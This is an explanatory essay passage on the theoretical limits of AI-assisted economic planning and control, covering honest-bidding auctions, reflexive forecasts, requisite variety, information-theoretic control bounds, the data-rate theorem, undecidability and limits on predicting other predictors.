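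Economists have designed rules that reward honesty. In one kind of sealed auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an hour of crane time is worth 100 to a factory and the highest rival bid is 80, the factory can bid 100, win and pay 80. Bidding more than 100 could make it pay more than the hour is worth, and bidding less could only make it lose an hour it could have bought for less than 100. A planner could use such auctions for many resources. But they work only if the bidder cares about the money, so a state factory that always gets its losses refunded has no reason to bid honestly. The more the planner makes each factory stay within its own budget, the more the system resembles a market.

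The last difficulty Zou raises is choosing what the plan should maximise. Somebody has to decide how much a hip operation is worth compared with a stretch of road. Markets give more weight to people with more money, and many socialists want a plan because it could use different weights. An AI can't find the right weights in shopping records, because the records already reflect how much money each shopper had.

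### A forecast that people can read

People may change their plans when they hear a forecast, whereas a storm doesn't change course because its forecast track has been published. Economists and social scientists call this effect of forecasts on people *reflexivity*. Suppose households normally buy 100 tonnes of sugar a week, and a planner correctly calculates that the jam-making season will add 10. It publishes a forecast of 110 tonnes. Shoppers who fear a shortage then buy an extra half tonne for every tonne the forecast is above 100, so sales reach 115 tonnes and the forecast is wrong.

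The planner can allow for this by looking for a forecast, f, that will still be right after people have heard it:

f = 110 + 0.5 × (f − 100)

The answer is 120. If shoppers reacted more strongly, buying 0.9 tonnes extra for each tonne, the answer would be 200, and at one tonne extra there would be no answer. A published forecast can therefore still be correct, but only if the forecaster knows how strongly people will react. Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem until the planner acts on it, for instance by sending more sugar to the shops.

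In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to government policy. In past data, years of high inflation had often been years of low unemployment, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern came from a time when people did not expect constant high inflation. Once they expected it, they built it into their wages and prices, and unemployment no longer stayed low. The *Lucas critique* is that a pattern seen under one policy may fail under another, because people act on what they expect the policy to be.

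The example of the steel user shows how this could defeat a planner that learns from data. Past records show that factories use 100 tonnes of steel for every 110 they request, so the AI starts dividing every request by 1.1. The manager notices and asks for 121, which gets him 110. When the AI learns the new pattern, he asks for 133. Records from before the rule changed, however many there are, contain no examples of how people behave afterwards.

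A planner could still improve its predictions by modelling people's aims instead of their habits, trying a new rule in a few towns first, or updating its model faster than people can adapt. These are versions of feedback control, and central banks do something similar when they adjust interest rates every few weeks. But people can learn to resist the planner's corrections, so its errors depend partly on how well they understand the planner. If a climate controller misjudges the effect of its particles, it can correct the dose without facing this problem.

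AI would help those people too. An essay from the University at Buffalo argues that planning would be impossible because a planning AI would have to model every other AI in the economy, including how those AIs model one another. That conclusion is too strong, because some averages remain predictable even though traders have always tried to guess one another's guesses. But the planner's job would probably get harder, because a factory manager with an AI could test thousands of differently worded requests and submit the one most likely to succeed. If the planner used an openly available model, the manager could test the requests on an exact copy of it, which isn't possible with a human official.

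### Testing a planner against a market

*The AI Economist*, an early experiment from the software company Salesforce in 2020, trained a program to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The researchers scored each tax policy by multiplying a measure of equality by total production, and the learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from tax economics. Even in this small economy, some workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The program set only the taxes, and the workers still chose what to make and traded at their own prices, so the experiment did not compare planning with a market.

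A newer simulation could let an AI allocate the wood and stone directly, but it could not easily test Hayek's argument. Programmers have to write every worker's skills and preferences into the code, so all the relevant knowledge is in one place before the planner starts. The simulation would also leave out the discoveries that matter to Boettke and Candela, unless the workers could invent products the programmers had never thought of.

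An experiment with real people could avoid the first problem. Economists have run laboratory markets for decades, privately telling each volunteer what an item is worth to them and paying them according to how well they trade. Researchers could let one group trade freely and have another report to an AI planner, which would divide up the goods. Both groups could have AI assistants, and the values could change without warning from round to round. If the planner regularly produced more total value, even after the volunteers had learned to mislead it, Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would look much weaker. To test discovery as well, researchers would need to give the volunteers materials to make something new with.

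## Limits that bind any controller

Better instruments, faster computers or more honest factory managers would ease many of the problems described so far. Some limits would remain because they follow from counting and logic, not from the properties of the system being controlled. They apply to every controller, however intelligent, but each depends on assumptions that people often leave out when they cite it.

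### Enough responses to go round

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out one of the oldest of these limits in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described a game in which one player, the disturbance, picks a row of the table below. The other, the controller, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
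| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

A controller who wants outcome a can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without column γ, she cannot get a against disturbance 3. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, c responses can produce a given outcome against at most c disturbances, so r disturbances leave at least r/c different outcomes. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three different outcomes.

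Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. If we measure variety in bits, so that each doubling of the number of possibilities adds one bit, the law becomes

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

The controller also has to find out which disturbance has arrived and send out its response. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can bring in 576,000 bits a day and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders, so his orders can match less than 4% of the enemy's 10 million bits. Similar counting explains why three adjustable quantities cannot give every region the rainfall its people want.

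The law depends on what counts as a separate disturbance. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) identifies this as the law's key assumption. A roof keeps out millions of raindrops without a different response to each. Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log₂ k bits. His example of a passive defence was a tortoise's shell. The law therefore shows only that a controller needs enough responses for the disturbances that require different treatment, not as many responses as the world has states.

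Even a controller with enough responses may choose the wrong one. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, add that the responses must also come at the right scale. Ants in a colony can make many different small movements, but they can move a large object only if many of them pull together. In the paper's examples from government, a single national education policy fails if each town has different needs, while letting each town set its own rules for international trade fails because trade needs a coordinated response. They prove that a controller matched to its environment must have at least as much variety as the environment at every scale. Comparing the variety of the controller and the environment can therefore prove that control is impossible, but it can't prove that control will work.

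*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that a controller that can respond on a large scale needs only a coarse description of its environment to counteract large changes. A thermostat, for example, can regulate a room's temperature without measuring the position of any molecule.

A related result, the *good regulator theorem*, concerns what a controller has to know. It is often summed up as "every good regulator contains a model of the system", but it applies only to the simplest of the regulators that keep the outcome as steady as possible. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) offers a version based on data compression. If a record of the system's behaviour has a much shorter description with the regulator switched on than with it switched off, the regulator probably shares information with the system. No program can always find the shortest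 description, so in practice researchers have to use an ordinary compression program instead. The result also doesn't show that the regulator contains a working copy of anything.

### What one bit of information can buy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, then at MIT, proved a limit on how much a measurement can help. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they measured disorder by *entropy*, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin down a system's state. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits. Their theorem is

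entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information gained by looking

Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and the only control is a button that flips it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off, which removes one bit of entropy. If there were also a button that always turned the lamp off, nobody would have to look.

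The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole in which different starting states never merge, so the total entropy stays the same. Any entropy the system loses must either pass to something else or be cancelled by the controller, using information it already has about the system. The amount cancelled cannot exceed the information the controller gained.

The common short version of the theorem, "one bit of information removes at most one extra bit of disorder", can be false if the comparison is with blind action from the same starting point. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of four states, so its entropy is two bits. One button sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Another sends 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Pressing either button blindly removes only half a bit. But an operator who learns one bit, whether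 the machine is in states 1 or 2 or in states 3 or 4, can always bring it to state 1. That removes both bits, 1.5 more than pressing a button blindly.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the theorem, explains that the theorem still holds because its "without looking" term is the best result across all starting uncertainties. Someone who knew that the machine was in state 1 or 2 could remove a full bit with the first button. Adding the one bit from looking gives a limit of two bits.

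Acting on a chaotic system without measuring it increases the uncertainty about its state if every available action magnifies small errors. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to an example that Boccaletti and colleagues used to illustrate the control of chaos, a rule that repeatedly updates a single number. With the rule's setting at 3.8, errors near the simplest orbit grow 1.8-fold at each step, which adds log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85, bits of uncertainty. A controller has to gain at least that much information at every step to keep its uncertainty from growing.

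Low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. A typhoon that is certain to hit Tokyo has less entropy than one that might miss, but it is a worse outcome. The original theorem covers only a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites a similar result for repeated actions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the approach to chaotic systems with many variables and uses it to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

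### How many bits per step

A controller needs an ongoing supply of information to keep an unstable system steady indefinitely. In the early 2000s, two pairs of engineers, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, worked out the *data-rate theorem*, which gives the minimum rate of information for *linear* systems, in which doubling an error doubles all its later effects.

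Suppose a controller knows only that the error lies somewhere within a certain interval.

1. During each step, the interval stretches by a factor a.
2. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R parts of the interval contains the error, so it narrows the interval by at most that factor.
3. A push moves the interval without narrowing it.

The uncertainty therefore stays bounded only if 2^R is at least a. If new disturbances keep arriving, R has to exceed the minimum:

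R > log₂ a

If an error grows fivefold at each step, as the pinball's does at each bounce, the controller needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information per step. Three bits per bounce are therefore enough, but no controller can manage with two, however well designed it is or strong its magnet.

A controller that sends messages of different lengths can handle a growth factor of five with an average of 2.32 bits per step, or slightly more. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) found in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the set of possible messages is the same at every step, it must contain at least the whole-number part of the growth factor *a*, plus one. A factor of five therefore requires six messages, because five would only just cancel the growth and small new disturbances would accumulate.

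If each bounce adds up to 0.1 mm of new error and the controller has M possible messages, the best guaranteed bound on the error is

0.1 mm / (1 − 5/M)

That is 0.6 mm with six messages, 0.27 mm with eight and just over 0.1 mm with a thousand. Information beyond the minimum helps a lot at first and then hardly at all.

Real disturbances can occasionally be much larger than planned, so a fixed set of intervals will eventually fail to contain one. Kostina and colleagues use an occasional message to check whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops applying corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again. With this method, a system whose errors grow less than twofold per step needs only one bit per step.

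### Many unstable directions

The atmosphere is unstable in many directions at once. For a linear system with growth factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the theorem becomes

R > sum of log₂ |λᵢ|, over every factor larger than 1

A controller needs no information about directions in which errors shrink. If errors double at every step in ten independent directions, it needs ten bits per step. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* finds that each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of messages.

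Suppose the large weather systems had a million unstable directions and errors in each doubled daily. A controller would need a million bits of information a day, or about 12 bits a second, which a telegraph could carry. But a cubic metre of air near the ground has room for about 8 billion of the smallest eddies. If errors in each doubled 50 times a second, controlling all the eddies in that cubic metre would take about 400 billion bits a second. A weather controller would have to leave the small eddies uncontrolled and treat their effects on larger ones as new disturbances.

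These figures are only illustrations, because the atmosphere isn't linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the same formula gives the minimum for holding a nonlinear system at a point of balance. Keeping the system within a region, or bringing it back from anywhere, may have a different minimum. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) also states that the sum of a nonlinear system's growth rates isn't automatically its threshold.

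Even for a linear system, the average number of bits doesn't fully determine how well a controller can limit errors. Suppose errors grow fivefold at each step and 5% of messages get lost. The chance of losing n messages in a row is 0.05^n, but by then the squared error has grown by a factor of 25^n. The product of the two, 1.25^n, grows without limit, so the average squared error is infinite even if each message contains a billion bits. To keep it finite, the loss rate has to be below 1 in 25, or 4%. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves more generally that if no message is certain to get through correctly, large errors will be far more common than a bell curve would suggest.

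The original theorem assumes perfect measurements and a limited communication link. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the sensor limits the information instead, as it usually does for the weather. They found that the minimum information needed is the same. The controller may need more than this minimum if the sensor leaves it with an oddly shaped range of possibilities, such as two separate clusters, but not if the sensor's errors follow a bell curve.

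A crude gauge can be good enough. Suppose it is typically wrong by 1 mm, errors grow fivefold between readings and there are no other disturbances. The controller's uncertainty settles at about 4.9 mm before each reading and 0.98 mm after it. Each reading cuts the uncertainty fivefold, so it provides exactly log₂ 5 bits of information. A gauge whose needle sticks at either end of its scale is much worse, because when the error is large, the reading shows only its direction, which is one bit. Once the error goes off the scale, this controller may never recover.

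### Questions that no program can answer

In the cases so far, the controller has lacked information. Computer science has examples where someone knows a system's state and laws exactly and still can't answer a question about its future. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer with a fixed list of rules and unlimited memory. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a machine that computed the program's answer about itself and then did the opposite, so the answer would be wrong.

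Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can behave like a Turing machine. The digits of its position act as the memory. Doubling a binary number such as 0.1011 moves every digit one place to the left, and suitably shaped forces can also change a digit. Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then the same question as whether the machine will ever stop. That question is *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case.

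Moore also asked whether fluids could compute. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a steady flow of frictionless fluid in a specially curved space that can carry out any computation. Some particle paths in this flow are undecidable. Others have since made the setting less exotic.

- Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, did the same for fluids with viscosity, again in certain curved spaces.
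- *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) constructs flat tables on which it is undecidable whether a ball will reach a given place or repeat its path. Some of the walls have a special wavy shape, unlike the bumpers of a pinball machine.
- OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 includes a result for viscous fluid in ordinary flat space, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). For any program, a computer can calculate a smooth force that stirs the fluid from rest so that a marked particle enters a fixed region only if the program stops.

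In the last case, someone can choose the flow, then work out the force that would produce it. This shows that a fluid can compute if an engineer can push on every part of it, but not that the weather computes anything. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) acknowledges that an earlier flat-space version, for frictionless fluid, needed infinite energy.

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that such examples "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". These limitations rarely affect forecasters, though, because a forecast covers a limited period. Whether a machine will *ever* stop is undecidable, but anyone can check whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that long. A ten-day weather forecast is a question of this kind, so it can be computed in principle, although the computation might take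 too long, as it might for an economic plan.

Forecasts are also approximate, while these constructions use unlimited digits. On a table a metre wide, placing a ball to within an atom's width fixes about 33 binary digits of its position. A machine with 33 digits of memory and 100 internal settings has about 28 trillion possible states. After that many steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself, so the question is decidable. Real noise keeps changing the remaining digits, so a forecaster would ask for the probability of each outcome instead.

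Undecidability matters more to someone who wants a guarantee. No program can correctly determine, for every possible combination of machine and controller, whether it will stay safe forever. But an engineer needs a guarantee for only one design and can choose one simple enough to check.

### No shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a limit on how quickly some processes can be forecast. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict what it will do faster than working through every step. The Moon's motion is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate its position in 2090 without calculating it for every day until then. Wolfram suggested that many complex systems have no such shortcut, and that this is why scientists find them so hard to understand.

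Irreducibility doesn't make forecasting impossible. A computer running a weather model also works through every step, but it finishes before the weather does because it takes each step faster. No one has proved that the weather or an economy is irreducible. Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that all change at once according to a simple rule.

Useful averages can also be predicted without simulating every step, even when the details can't. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that describe groups of cells in cellular automata instead of single cells. They found that even irreducible automata can be predictable at this coarser level.

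Under one rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. The resulting pattern can look random. But if we divide the cells into groups of three and look only at every third step, a group will be entirely black at the next look only if it and the groups on both sides are entirely black now. A solid stretch of 100 black groups therefore loses one group from each end at every look and disappears after 50 looks. This happens whatever the surrounding cells do, so we can predict it without following them.

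The objection to Wolfram is convincing, but the coarse rule discards nearly everything about the pattern, and what remains may not be what anyone wanted to know. For example, a government can't work out from a correct forecast of the national harvest whether a particular town will have enough food. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* also raises the possibility that an undecidable system could have a decidable coarse description, but someone still has to find a useful one.

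There may be no general method for telling which systems are easy to predict and which are hard. Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On the predictability of coupled automata*, studied identical automata that all respond to a shared signal. They found that these systems divide sharply into easy and hard to predict, depending on whether the rule for the signal stays the same when the automata's states swap labels. But they also proved that no program can test every rule for this property.

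### Predicting another predictor

Wolpert's results concern a predictor that, like a planner, is part of the world it predicts. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes an *inference device* as anything in the universe that someone can set up with a question and that later gives an answer. The results don't depend on the laws of physics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the same description to observation, memory and control.

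No such device can answer every question correctly. Suppose a device shows a green light for yes and a red light for no, and someone asks whether its next light will be red. Either answer would be wrong, because green would mean that the light will be red, and red would mean that it won't. This is a version of the liar paradox, and more computing power doesn't help.

Similarly, two predictors cannot both be infallible about each other if each can be told either to match the other's choice or to differ from it, whatever the other has been told. Suppose Anna and Ben each have to raise a red or a green flag at noon. If Anna has to match Ben's colour and Ben has to differ from Anna's, they can't both succeed, because the flags would have to match and differ at once. Wolpert also defines a much more powerful *strong inference device*, the counterpart of a computer that can imitate any other, and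 proves that no universe can contain more than one.

These results rule out guaranteed success on every question, but they rely on many questions that nobody needs answered. For example, a weather forecaster doesn't need to predict the opposite of her own forecast. The results also allow one predictor to be right about another nearly all the time, if the other isn't trying to prove it wrong.

The limit matters most in a contest, such as one between a planner's AI and a factory manager's. If the manager gains by doing whatever the planner doesn't expect, they can't both reliably predict each other's choices, however much computing power they have. But neither side needs to make such predictions. For example, a tax office can pick returns to audit at random, so that cheats can't predict which ones it will check and it doesn't need to predict who will cheat.
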